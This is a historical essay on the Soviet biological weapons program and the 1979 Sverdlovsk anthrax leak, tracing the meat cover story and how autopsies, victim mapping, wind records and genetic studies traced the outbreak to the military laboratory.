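Ovchinnikov also needed a military ally. Smirnov had spent the late 1960s defending his program against officers who thought it solved no problems and was unnecessary given nuclear weapons. With Ovchinnikov's help, Smirnov could promise them new kinds of weapons and warn that the Americans would develop them first. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a 2025 comparison of the Soviet and Iraqi programs, Smithson also credits Ovchinnikov with reviving the leadership's interest. She calls a 1969 CIA assessment, which described the Soviet military as skeptical about biological weapons, "far off the mark". But the CIA may have been right about the skepticism at the time, since Smithson writes that Soviet commanders had come to think the weapons less important.

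Lobbying is the best-documented explanation, partly because scientists were the people willing to talk. They knew about the Academy's role and very little about the General Staff's, and they risked nothing by blaming Ovchinnikov, an ambitious academician who had died in 1988. His campaign helps to explain why the program became so large and why it turned to genetic engineering, but not why it had to be offensive. The treaty allowed research on vaccines and detection, and a government that took the ban seriously could have given the biologists their laboratories for that. Someone above them had to want the weapons, or at least see no objection to making them.

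### What were the weapons for?

Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked the scientists they interviewed how the army meant to use their work. The scientists could only guess, but they believed the General Staff planned for five kinds of war, from an all-out nuclear exchange to a local conventional conflict. Zilinskas infers the possible uses from their guesses and from what is known of Soviet strategy. He excludes battlefield use because the program developed no weapons for close combat.

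Zilinskas suggests that the Soviet Union might have used biological weapons to cause epidemics that would slow American recovery after a full nuclear exchange, and to attack livestock and crops if the war dragged on. In a European war with limited use of nuclear weapons, nonlethal agents could have disabled the defenders of ports and airfields while leaving the facilities intact for advancing Soviet troops. Zilinskas thinks the army would probably not have used biological weapons in a conventional war unless it was losing.

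Smithson relies heavily on Alibek and is much more definite. She writes that Soviet doctrine for total war reserved smallpox and plague for strategic targets and assigned other agents to reinforcements and supplies behind the front. Her account includes the disputed germ warheads for intercontinental missiles. It also describes the weapons list as it stood after Alibek and a general revised it in 1989, so it is poor evidence of what anyone intended in 1971.

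The conflict with China best fits the date of the decision. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border in 1969, and Soviet officials then sounded out Americans about a possible strike on China's nuclear sites. Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. The scientists who named China as the target reasoned that nuclear weapons alone would not have been enough against its huge population.

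Even the leading authorities are unsure about this. In his notes on Leitenberg's July 2012 talk, Wellerstein wrote that the Soviets were apparently not thinking of using the weapons on China. Two years later Leitenberg included both China and Europe among the targets, but only because Soviet aircraft could reach them, which is little evidence that the army planned to attack them.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas also considered whether the weapons were meant for sabotage or terrorism, the Bangor Daily News reported. Pasechnik, too, suggested that Soviet doctrine may have included releasing germs covertly in cities so that Moscow could deny responsibility. But saboteurs need very little material, so sabotage poorly explains factories that could make thousands of tons.

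The program's secrecy suggests that its purpose was not deterrence, since a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to answer germ warfare in kind, but after 1972 no Soviet leader could make such a threat without admitting a breach of the treaty. Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners gave up deterrence for surprise. In his University of Maryland slides, Leitenberg argues that the mobilization plants imply an intention to use the weapons, and that after 1971 such use could not have been retaliation. His argument holds only if the planners knew that the American program had ended. Officers who believed in a secret American arsenal could have seen the plants as insurance.

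Soviet leaders may also have had no clear purpose in mind. Leitenberg suggests that if the army lacked good ways to deliver the agents, the whole effort was a weapons program "run amok", with no legislature or independent body to question it. He describes the Ministry of Defense as "not enthused" by the expansion and says it partly kept to its old methods. Zilinskas, his co-author, thinks that probably nobody in the General Staff opposed the new technology. Both could be right if the generals accepted a well-funded program without much idea of what to do with the results. Carus writes that almost nothing is known about the military role of these weapons, which makes military purpose the hardest of the four explanations to test.

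### Why the risk looked small

Exposure could have endangered the Western credit and technology that Brezhnev wanted. In May 1972, a month after the treaty signing, he and Nixon met at a summit that opened a period of better relations. Zilinskas quotes a remark that Brezhnev reportedly made to the Politburo in 1971, promising to accept Western help for a while and continue "massive military programs" all the same. The quotation comes secondhand, from an American article on an intelligence operation. Zilinskas also suggests that the biological program may have helped Brezhnev reassure opponents of better relations, but the program was so secret that few of them could have known about it.

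Exposure seemed unlikely. The treaty had no inspectors, and Cross (2021) notes that American officials had thought Moscow unlikely to accept on-site checks of any kind. The Soviet Union could veto action in the Security Council, and its civilian drug industry provided cover. Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the secret among six factors behind the decision. Even if another government caught the Soviet Union cheating, the treaty set no penalty, and the United States was destroying the biological weapons it might have threatened to use in response.

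This calculation proved sound for the men who made the decision. Brezhnev died in 1982, seven years before Pasechnik defected. Wellerstein observes that later, reforming leaders inherit the lie and face the consequences of such a violation.

The leadership may have paid less attention to the danger at home. Smithson dates the smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, which followed an open-air weapons test, to July 1971, about five months before the Central Committee approved the expansion. Safety is not among Zilinskas's six factors, and it is not known whether anyone in the Politburo had heard of the outbreak.

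### Motives under a ban that nobody could check

Because the treaty provided for no inspections, a frightened government and a cynical one could both sign it, build weapons in secret and accuse the other side of cheating. Soviet officials who doubted the American threat had no independent report to cite against it, so biologists who wanted laboratories, generals defending a stagnant program and intelligence officers who inflated their figures could all rely on the claim that the threat was real.

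Inspections might have reassured officials who were truly afraid, though Petrovsky's response to Fort Detrick suggests that a few visits would not have been enough. Inspections would also have given the opportunists a reason to expect exposure. That threat of exposure would probably have mattered more in the Soviet case, because there is better evidence that officials acted from ambition than from fear.

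## What happened in Sverdlovsk in April 1979?

Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, is an industrial city about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. In 1979 it had 1.2 million people, its factories made tanks and rockets, and the government restricted visits by foreigners. The army had opened its biological institute there in 1949, at an old infantry school outside the city limits. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* recounts that the city had grown around the site by the 1960s, when the Ministry of Defense decided to enlarge anthrax production there anyway. The army made its weapons there, beside apartment blocks, and tested them on a remote island.

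About 5,000 people lived inside Compound 19. According to the main scientific account, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), Compound 32, an ordinary army base with some 10,000 residents, lay to the south. Beyond it were a crowded neighborhood of single-story houses and then a ceramics factory with about 1,500 daytime workers. The city ended about four kilometers from Compound 19.

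### What failed at Compound 19

The best-known account of the accident comes from Alibek, who was working in Siberia that year and heard the story from others. He writes that on the last Friday of March, a technician in the anthrax plant took out a clogged exhaust filter and left a note asking for a new one. The afternoon shift supervisor did not copy the note into the logbook. The night shift checked the log, found nothing unusual and started the machines. A worker noticed that the filter was missing only several hours later.

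Scientific American describes a failure in the air-handling system, based on interviews with people who had worked in the city or knew the institute's staff. In this version, the day crew removed two filters on Monday, 2 April, to check them, and later claimed to have warned the operations center. The night crew never received the message. Another filter burst under the strain, and the crew needed three hours to shut everything down.

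A third version appears in a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald. A retired counterintelligence officer told Alexander Pashkov, a local journalist, that telephone intercepts from the laboratory showed a technician had forgotten to replace a safety filter.

All three versions attribute the leak to a missing filter, but they may not be independent. Scientific American acknowledges that many of its facts had already appeared in print, some of them from defectors. None of the versions comes from a named person who was in the building. The program's records remain closed, and Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk* notes that Western inspectors have never seen the facility. As late as 1998, a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, insisted that the institute had held only a few ampoules of anthrax bacteria for testing vaccines. A missing filter is the most likely explanation,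 but nobody outside the Russian military can prove it.

The accounts also disagree about when the leak happened. Alibek dates it to the night of Friday, 30 March, based on a colleague who recalled learning of the first death the following Monday. Scientific American implies the night of 2 April. Meselson and colleagues put it in the daytime on Monday, 2 April. Five of their patients lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32. The classes began that morning, and the men went home every evening, so a leak on Friday night would have missed them. Alibek suspected that the KGB had changed the dates in the medical records, but the reservists' dates came from relatives and friends, and in one case from a diary.

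A leak on Monday night also fits the evidence poorly, because the reservists had gone home and the wind had shifted by late evening. The date of 2 April is therefore fairly secure, but the hour is less certain. The witnesses may have remembered the mistake correctly but attributed it to the wrong shift.

It is also unclear when Moscow found out. According to Alibek, nobody alerted the Ministry of Defense on the night of the leak. Scientific American reports that the compound's commander alerted the ministry once he learned of the accident, and it told him to keep quiet. No one warned the city in either account.

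### The outbreak

The first recorded patient fell ill on Wednesday, 4 April. That day Yakov Klipnitzer, the chief doctor at Hospital 20 in the south of the city, telephoned Margarita Ilyenko, who ran the smaller Hospital 24. He had seen two patients from her hospital die of what looked like severe pneumonia, and he wanted to know whether others were dying. Within two days people were dying at both hospitals. Some patients felt better after first aid, set off for home and collapsed in the street.

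These remembered dates may be slightly too early. The first dated death in Meselson and colleagues' table is on 8 April, although four deaths have no date. Relatives told the researchers about fever, shortness of breath, coughing and vomiting. Those who died lived an average of three days after their first symptoms. Raisa Smirnova, a 32-year-old worker at the ceramics factory, told the New York Times that a colleague had asked her why her hands were blue. She spent a week unconscious in the hospital and survived.

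Most of the victims were middle-aged men. None was younger than 24, and Meselson and colleagues could not explain the absence of children. The researchers' table lists 18 women among the 66 dead, although a Los Angeles Times report reprinted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn counted only two among the known victims. Alibek recalls that some Western analysts wondered whether Soviet scientists had made a weapon that attacked only males.

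On 10 April, Faina Abramova, a retired pathologist, performed an autopsy on a 37-year-old reservist who had trained at Compound 32. Bleeding around the brain and damage to the lymph nodes pointed to anthrax, which she had not expected. A laboratory confirmed the diagnosis on 11 April. Ambulances had been taking patients to whichever hospital served the district, but from 12 April most suspected cases went to Hospital 40, where the staff set up separate areas for screening, intensive care and autopsies.

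New cases then fell week by week. The last recorded patient became ill on 15 May and survived. The last death came a day later.

### The response and the meat story

A commission in the Chkalovsky district, where most of the patients lived and worked, directed the first measures. Around 10 April a regional commission took over. Its members included Pyotr Burgasov, the Soviet Deputy Minister of Health, who had worked at Compound 19 in the 1950s.

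Medical teams visited patients' homes across the city. They gave the antibiotic tetracycline to everyone in the household, disinfected kitchens and sickrooms, and took samples of meat. In the worst-hit neighborhood, fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and workers paved several dirt streets. Crews packed the dead in coffins with chlorinated lime and buried them in a separate part of a city cemetery. From mid-April, clinics in the district offered anthrax vaccine to healthy people aged 18 to 55. About 80 percent of the 59,000 eligible people took at least one dose.

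American intelligence misjudged the military's role in the response. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) summarizes a CIA memorandum from about 1980, which reported that military forces had dealt with the outbreak almost alone. Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers had taken little or no part in the medical work. Alibek does mention sentries around the plant, which may have contributed to the confusion.

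Burgasov told the city's doctors that the source of the anthrax was contaminated meat from a village about 15 kilometers away. Posters and newspaper articles warned people against uninspected meat and sick animals. Officials at checkpoints on the roads from the south seized and burned uninspected meat. Alibek adds that the authorities jailed several black-market vendors to make the story more convincing, and that KGB officers posing as doctors brought families falsified death certificates.

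Blaming contaminated meat was a clever choice because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the revolution, and that April sheep really were dying of it in villages south of the city. Health officials would also have ordered many of the same precautions if the meat had been to blame. But Viktor Romanenko, who worked for the city's epidemiological service, told the New York Times he had known at once that the explanation was false. The timing and pattern of the cases suggested a single release into the air. He and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat because, he said, "the task was to defend the honor of the country."

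KGB officers took the medical records from Romanenko's office and also took hospital files, but Ilyenko kept her own notes at home and the pathologists kept some of their evidence. Before Smirnova could leave the hospital, KGB agents brought her a document to sign that forbade her to talk about the events for 25 years.

The secrecy worked better on outsiders than on residents. Donald Ellis, an American physicist living in Sverdlovsk on an exchange program, noticed nothing unusual. But Alevtina Nekrasova, whose father died in the outbreak, told the Los Angeles Times that people had stayed at home with their windows shut, terrified and waiting for symptoms. Many residents already suspected the secret compound.

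### Did the cleanup make things worse?

The army had expected the deaths to stop within days. A general who was there later told Alibek that he and his colleagues could not understand why people kept dying for a month and a half. Alibek argues that hosing and scrubbing during the cleanup threw settled spores back into the air and caused a second wave of cases.

Meselson and colleagues have a simpler explanation. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease, so people exposed on the same day may fall ill a month apart. The researchers thought that few people, if any, had inhaled spores stirred up later. The timing supports them, because fire crews began hosing down buildings on 22 April, when about three quarters of the victims were already dead, and the number of new cases kept falling afterward. The cleanup could have caused some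 skin infections, which are much less dangerous. Two survivors told the researchers they had contracted the skin form.

### What secrecy did to medical care

The army already knew what the disease was, but the city's doctors had to work it out for themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times report in Dawn, officials told the hospitals only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease. For the first week, the doctors treated what looked like pneumonia in patients spread across several hospitals. Scientific American suggests that the local health authorities might have saved more lives if they had known what they were facing.

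According to the 1994 study, at least 21 of the 66 people who died were dead by the end of 11 April, the day the laboratory confirmed anthrax. A warning on 3 April would have come before the first recorded illness. Doctors could then have given antibiotics to people who had been downwind, starting before symptoms appeared, when treatment works best. It is impossible to say how many lives this would have saved. Thousands of people might have needed the drugs, and they would have had to keep taking them for weeks, because some victims fell ill a month or more after the leak.

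The meat story did further harm after the diagnosis. At least 27 of the dead fell ill on 12 April or later, when doctors knew the disease was anthrax but the official source was wrong. Giving antibiotics to patients' households made sense if the family had shared a meal. But anthrax is not contagious, so the people who most needed protection were those who had been in the same places as the victims on 2 April, including the other workers in the ceramics factory's pipe shop, where ten of about 450 people fell ill. The vaccination campaign covered people whose clinics were in the district, so it could miss someone who only worked there or had come for a week of reserve training.

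Still, some of the measures probably helped, even though officials had justified them with a false story. Many of the patients' relatives needed antibiotics because they lived in the path of the spores. A leaflet dated 18 April gave meat as the cause but listed fever and coughing among the symptoms, so it may have led some people to see a doctor in time.

### Boris Yeltsin's part

Boris Yeltsin, later the first president of post-Soviet Russia, had been the region's Communist Party chief since 1976. Alibek writes that Yeltsin ordered the cleanup and met daily with General Smirnov, the head of the weapons program. A senior officer told Alibek that Yeltsin became so angry at the army's lack of cooperation that he went to Compound 19 and demanded to be let in. The guards refused, on the orders of Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov.

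Yeltsin gave his own version in 1992, when he publicly blamed the military for the outbreak. In the interview that Wampler and Blanton quote, he said that after learning of the weapons work he went to the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, who telephoned Ustinov and ordered the production facilities scrapped. Neither story is easy to check, since Alibek's informant is anonymous and Yeltsin was explaining his own long silence. How much the army told Yeltsin in April 1979 remains uncertain, but he ran the region while its posters attributed the outbreak to meat, and he does not warn residents in either version.

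### How many people died?

Estimates of the death toll have ranged from about 40 to 2,000.

| Deaths | Source of the figure |
|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | A Soviet émigré, in American intelligence reports of October 1979 |
| About 1,000 | An émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, early 1980 |
| 200 to 2,000 | A US Air Force summary of estimates, 1980 |
| 64 | Soviet physicians visiting the United States, 1988 |
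| 68 | The Russian government's list for compensating families, 1992 |
| 66 | Meselson and colleagues, 1994 |
| 105 | A scientist from the Sverdlovsk facility, as told to Alibek |

Meselson and colleagues started with the 68 names on the compensation list and removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax. They then added an unidentified man whose autopsy did, for a total of 66 deaths. The Soviet government's figure of 64 was nearly right, although its account of the cause was false.

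The compensation list came from KGB records, which is a reason to distrust it, so the researchers compared it with other sources. Hospital lists marked 48 people as dead, and 46 of them were on the compensation list. The compensation list also included 41 of the 42 people whom the pathologists' notes recorded as anthrax deaths. In the part of the cemetery reserved for the victims, 61 graves had names from the list, and five had missing or illegible nameplates. If the KGB had left out dozens of people who died in the city's hospitals, the other sources should have contained more names that were missing from the list.

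Ilyenko's notes for 20 April record 45 deaths. It is unclear whether she meant the whole city or only her own hospital. If she meant the city, her figure matches the number of dated deaths up to that day in the 1994 table.

The number of people who fell ill and recovered is much less certain. The Soviet physicians reported 96 cases, which would mean 32 survivors. Meselson and colleagues could document only 11, and mild cases may have gone unrecorded.

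If the list is missing a large group of deaths, they were most likely in Compound 19. It had its own hospital, so people who died there might not appear in the city's records, and the researchers did no interviews there. In Compound 32, residents confirmed that all their dead were on the list. The list names five people who lived in Compound 19. If Alibek's figure of 105 is right, about 40 deaths are missing from the list. That is hard to rule out but seems unlikely, because the workers closest to the leak had received regular anthrax vaccinations.

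## How do we know the anthrax came from the military laboratory?

In 1980 nobody outside the Soviet Union could examine a patient, a body or the compound. The first report with the right place and date appeared that January in *Possev*, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt. It said an explosion at a military site had sent a cloud of bacteria over the city. In March the US embassy in Moscow asked what had happened, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry replied within days that people had eaten meat from sick animals, sold in breach of veterinary rules. The US government rejected this explanation and maintained that spores had escaped into the air from a biological weapons plant, but it kept most of its evidence secret, so outside scientists could not judge it.

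Meselson, who advised the CIA on the outbreak that year, thought the meat explanation might be true. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, an interview he gave at the age of 94, he recalled that textbooks put the incubation period of anthrax at five to seven days, but new patients had kept appearing for six weeks. Infected meat kept in refrigerators seemed to explain the late cases better than a cloud that passed only once. The evidence for a cloud came partly from a doctor who had emigrated from Sverdlovsk to Israel and had not treated any of the patients himself. Meselson also found that four of the villages where a Soviet veterinary journal had reported sick livestock lay in a straight line. He supposed that a highway running south from the city might explain this.

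### The Soviet physicians' account

Soviet medical journals published little about the outbreak in 1980, and nothing about deaths. In August 1986 Meselson met four of the physicians who had gone from Moscow to Sverdlovsk to deal with it. In April 1988 Burgasov and two colleagues came to the United States and presented their findings to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists.

*The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) gives the Soviet physicians' account. They had diagnosed 79 intestinal cases, 64 of them fatal, and 17 skin cases, none fatal. They attributed the outbreak to a single 29-ton lot of bone meal, a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste, which they said a plant at Aramil, southeast of the city, had failed to sterilize properly. By their account, the bone meal went on sale on 25 March, the first animal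 fell ill on 29 March, and owners slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat privately. Almost a third of the intestinal cases were workers at the ceramics factory, which had received cattle carcasses for sale on 8 April. The only child who fell ill, a six-year-old girl, survived. The physicians explained that families kept scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work, and that schools served only inspected meat.

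Much of this had precedents. In 1952 contaminated bone meal had infected hundreds of pigs in Ohio and neighboring states, and in 1927 an outbreak in the Russian city of Yaroslavl, probably from sausage, had killed 27 people. One of the visitors, Vladimir Nikiforov, also showed color autopsy photographs of the victims' intestines covered with bleeding lesions.

The account persuaded some eminent scientists. The Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote after a trip to Moscow in 1986 that it was "very likely to be true", according to the NZ Herald. Meselson called it plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks, and urged the US government to review its own version.

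How far Meselson believed the meat explanation is disputed. He told Statecraft that he had only written down what the Russians told him, had no firm belief either way, and should have made this clearer. Connor (1993), in *How the Russians poisoned their own*, misread him by quoting him as finding no evidence of inhalation anthrax, since that sentence comes from the part of Meselson's article that summarizes the physicians' account. But elsewhere in the article, Meselson wrote in his own voice that further Soviet cooperation might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". This suggests he leaned toward the meat explanation, even if he still wanted better evidence. He and three colleagues who attended the 1988 meetings later said the explanation had seemed plausible to them but needed more data on the patients and the autopsies.

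### What would tell meat from air?

The patients' symptoms could not establish whether they had swallowed the spores or inhaled them. In both forms of the disease, the bacteria release a toxin that soon spreads through the whole body, so the symptoms can be too similar for a doctor to tell the two apart.

Official secrecy was also weak evidence of a laboratory leak. In *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) compared seven well-studied outbreaks and found that late government action and false public information recur when a laboratory is the source. They offer these signs as a way to frame hypotheses, not as proof of origin. The signs were especially weak in the Soviet Union because, before Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, the government did not release even ordinary health statistics and might well have covered up a natural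 outbreak too.

Contaminated meat and an airborne leak would produce different patterns of illness. Swallowed spores should first damage the lymph nodes that drain the gut, while inhaled spores should first damage those in the chest. The victims of bad meat should be the people who bought it and their families, whereas a cloud would infect people in its path, wherever they lived and whatever they ate. If people caught the disease from animals, the animals must have fallen ill first, but a cloud would infect both on the same day.

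### The autopsies

When the KGB took the hospital files, it left behind the tissue samples, which Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg had preserved in paraffin blocks. The two pathologists also kept their own notes on 42 of the dead. Grinberg told Connor that he had shown the samples to nobody because they were the pathologists' "intellectual property", and that he had not been in contact with the security services about them.

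In 1992 they re-examined the material with David Walker, an American pathologist, and Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated patients in Sverdlovsk. Yampolskaya was one of the four physicians Meselson met in Moscow and had helped to present the meat explanation. She co-wrote the resulting paper, *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993).

All 42 bodies had bleeding and dead tissue in the chest lymph nodes that drain the lungs, and 11 also had a patch of pneumonia where the spores had apparently entered. Only nine bodies had inflamed lymph nodes in the gut. Bleeding lesions did appear in the wall of the stomach or intestines in 39 bodies, but the pathologists concluded that most or all of these came late, after bacteria from the chest had spread through the blood. Nikiforov's photographs had therefore shown real damage, but an audience that saw only the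 intestines would naturally have blamed food.

The argument had a gap, which Meselson noticed before publication. In a letter of August 1992, now in the Meselson Archive, he asked the two Russians for published evidence that intestinal anthrax leaves the chest unharmed. Without it, a skeptic could say that damage to the chest nodes was also a late effect of bacteria in the blood. They referred him to a Russian book from the 1930s, but according to the published paper, nobody had studied the pathology of intestinal anthrax in cases with a confirmed food source. Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, still judged that the overall pattern of damage pointed strongly to inhalation. The damage found in 42 chests but only nine guts supports him, since a disease that began in the gut should rarely have spared the nodes beside it.

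Walker went further and told Connor that the findings were "a smoking gun" for a breach of the treaty. He pointed out that doctors had reported only 11 cases of inhalation anthrax anywhere since 1960. The autopsies could show that the victims had breathed in the spores, but not where the spores came from. Burning infected carcasses or processing them in a rendering plant might conceivably have put spores into the air, and in November 1992 Meselson listed that possibility among the open questions.

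### Where the victims had been

To find the source, the researchers had to map where the victims had been. Meselson insisted in a letter to a colleague, also in the Meselson Archive, that the mapping was independent of the autopsies. The team had planned it before leaving for Russia in June 1992 and brought interview forms and weather data for 1979. A mistake in the pathology would not have affected the map.

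Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist married to Meselson, directed the interviews. She and her Russian colleagues visited the addresses on the government's list of the dead. They spoke to relatives and friends of 43 of the people listed, and gathered information on nine survivors in the same way. They mainly wanted to know where each person had worked and spent the days before falling ill.

Meselson and colleagues knew where 66 patients, dead and surviving, had lived and worked. They marked each patient's probable daytime location in the week of 2 April on a satellite photograph. They placed most patients at their workplaces, but placed pensioners, night workers, the unemployed and people on vacation at their homes, and anyone who lived, worked or trained on a military base at that base. Of the 66 patients, 57 fell in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, from Compound 19 to the southern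 edge of the city.

Three of the other nine worked outside the strip but lived in it. The researchers counted them at their homes instead, which brought the total in the strip to 60. That choice favored their conclusion, but the pattern was clear without it. Of the remaining six, a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker had jobs that might have taken them into the strip, and another was working temporarily in the same district. One was on vacation, and the researchers knew too little about the last.

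Infected meat could explain part of this map. Eighteen of the known patients worked at the ceramics factory, where the Soviet physicians had said infected meat was on sale. The five reservists from other parts of the city were harder to explain. Food at the base might have infected them, but that would require a separate delivery of infected meat to the base, which the physicians had not mentioned. In 1988 they had denied that any military personnel fell ill.

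The reservists also helped to answer the objection that had impressed Meselson in 1980, that a single cloud could not have caused six weeks of cases. The case table gives onset dates of 11, 12, 25 and 27 April for four of the five, so men who had been at the same base in the same week fell ill as much as 16 days apart. The short incubation period in the textbooks was based on very few human cases, and in the monkey experiments the delay had reached about 90 days. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the most common delay before a fatal illness was nine or ten days, and the last patient fell ill after 43 days.

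### The animals and the wind

Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages south of the city, all along a line extending the strip into the countryside. The farthest, Abramovo, was 50 kilometers from Compound 19. It had about 100 houses and lost seven sheep and a cow. Residents told the researchers that nobody in the village had caught the disease, which is odd if meat from such animals was killing dozens of people in the city. Burgasov, who had told the city's doctors to blame meat, supplied some of the documents on the animals.

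The dates also count against the bone meal explanation, which required sick animals in March. The earliest animal deaths for which Meselson and colleagues found a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, a day after the first recorded human case. Other papers mentioned a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April. If the March sheep had anthrax, it fell ill before the leak, which is possible because the disease already existed in the region. The Soviet physicians had also mentioned at least eight affected villages and settlements, and the study does not show whether all of them lay on the line.

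A leak could explain the infected meat that the physicians said they had found in patients' refrigerators. Sheep and cattle downwind would have caught anthrax from the cloud, and some owners may have sold the carcasses.

The line through the patients and the villages runs from slightly west of north to slightly east of south. The city's airport, ten kilometers east of the ceramics factory, recorded the wind every three hours. Between the reservists' arrival on Monday morning and the first illness on Wednesday, the wind blew along this line only on Monday, 2 April, when it came steadily from the north-northwest from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of the airport's reports showed wind from that direction.

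The weather data are the most persuasive part of the case because they did not depend on anyone's memory or diagnosis. The researchers got them from an archive in Colorado. Soviet officials are very unlikely to have altered the reports in 1979 in a way that incriminated the army.

Spores travel downwind, so the source had to be at or beyond the strip's northern end, where Compound 19 stood. If it had been much farther north, there should have been a trail of patients north of the compound too, and there was none. Spores from the bone meal plant at Aramil, southeast of the city, would have blown away from the victims.

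The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quotes Meselson calling the study "definitive proof" when it appeared in 1994. Before he changed his view, he had already noticed in 1980 that four villages lay in a line, and had calculated how a cloud might travel. But he lacked the addresses and workplaces of the people who died, which only a visit to the city could supply. Looking back, he told the New York Times that a completely crazy story can be made plausible by the way someone designs it.

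### Why were there so many cases far from the source?

In September 1992 the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskiye Vesti* reported the doubts of General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who headed Yeltsin's committee on chemical and biological disarmament. One objection was that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused many more cases close to the compound than farther away. The map showed many victims around the ceramics factory, nearly three kilometers downwind.

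Meselson and colleagues used a standard model of how a plume spreads. As a cloud drifts, it grows wider and taller, so the spores in it become more dilute. The model predicts that a person on the plume's centerline would inhale one-fortieth as many spores 3 kilometers from the source as they would at 0.3 kilometers.

But the number of victims also depends on how many people the plume reaches. The total exposure of everyone along a line across its full width falls only fourfold over the same distance, because the plume widens. At 3 kilometers it is about ten times as wide, so if population density is the same, it reaches about ten times as many people. Each receives one-fortieth of the exposure, so the total is a quarter as large.

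If the risk of disease rises in proportion to exposure, a street crossing the plume at 3 kilometers should have about a quarter as many cases as a similar street at 0.3 kilometers. The objection was in effect based on a ratio of one-fortieth. Cases could fall even more slowly with distance if some people are so susceptible that a small exposure makes them ill.

Population density also varied. The most crowded places, the neighborhood of small houses and the ceramics factory, were beyond the two compounds. Nobody outside the military knew exactly where people inside the compounds had been that Monday, and vaccination would have protected some of the staff. The researchers concluded only that the distribution of cases was "not inconsistent" with a source at Compound 19. This caution was appropriate because the plume model removes an objection but does not identify the source by itself.

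The model fits the animal cases less well than the human ones. At Abramovo the calculated exposure was less than a tenth of that at the ceramics factory, yet about 2 percent of the village's sheep fell ill, roughly the same proportion as among workers in the factory's pipe shop. The researchers inferred that sheep are more susceptible than people. This is reasonable, because earlier experiments had found sheep more susceptible than monkeys, but nobody had tested it on people.

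### How much escaped?

The researchers estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped into the air. They worked backward from the pipe shop, where about 2 percent of the workers fell victim. They used the plume model to calculate what share of the escaped spores a worker there would have inhaled. To calculate the total release, they also needed to know what dose would kill 2 percent of people.

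Nobody has measured the lethal dose of inhaled anthrax in people, and experiments on monkeys gave conflicting results, so the researchers made two estimates of how much was released. The lower one used a large set of monkey experiments and assumed that susceptibility varies so widely that a very small exposure can kill the most vulnerable people. The higher one, about 150 times larger, used a different experiment, in which the monkeys were more resistant, and assumed that everyone is equally susceptible. Allowing for differences between people would have lowered it, so it is probably too high if the rest of the model is right.

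Even the higher figure covers only the anthrax that escaped, so it does not show how much the compound held. It also does not show what the staff were doing, because either a production plant running without a filter or a laboratory experiment could have released a gram. Meselson told Statecraft that he did not know whether the story of the missing filter was true. He thought the staff might have been making an aerosol, a fine airborne suspension, to test its effects on monkeys. The vaccine work that Russian officers described could also have required airborne spores.

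### One strain or several?

Geneticists later tried to identify the bacteria in the pathologists' tissue samples. In *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (1998), Paul Jackson and colleagues examined a short stretch of DNA that varies in length between strains. Scientists then knew of five versions, and any one strain carries only one. Samples from 11 victims contained at least four of the five. A single batch of contaminated bone meal would be hard to square with such a mixture, which raised the suspicion that Soviet scientists had deliberately combined strains.

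Later work made it less certain that the samples contained a mixture of strains. Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, noted that one version had dominated in 9 of 13 samples and was the only one in some. They found a rare mutation in their best-preserved sample and searched for it in the other 12. All seven that gave a usable result carried the mutation, and none showed the common alternative. One of the seven had seemed to contain three strains in the earlier test. The other samples with mixed results had too little usable DNA to check.

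Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered nearly the whole genome of the bacteria from two victims. Nearly 99 percent of the DNA they read did not match anthrax, as expected from human tissue. The bacterial genomes were almost identical, with no sign of a mixture. The researchers looked for antibiotic-resistance mutations and traces of genetic engineering, and found neither.

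A single dominant strain now seems more likely, but the dispute is not over. The two victims in the 2016 study were not among those whose samples had looked mixed in 1998, so their genomes could not refute the earlier result, as Sahl and colleagues acknowledge. The preservative had also broken the DNA into short pieces, which makes errors more common. A few samples from the original 11 remain unexplained.

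The genetic evidence does little to show whether the anthrax came from a leak or from contaminated meat. The strain is close to those found in nature, as one would expect if it came from sick sheep, but also if a weapons program had picked a virulent natural strain and altered it as little as possible. The closest known relatives of the Sverdlovsk bacteria are two vaccine strains, one of them Russian, which suggests but does not prove a laboratory ancestry. Alibek wrote that the army's strain, known as 836, came from a rodent in Kirov in the 1950s. Okinaka and colleagues found their results consistent with this, but they assigned the bacteria to a group found across Europe and Asia.

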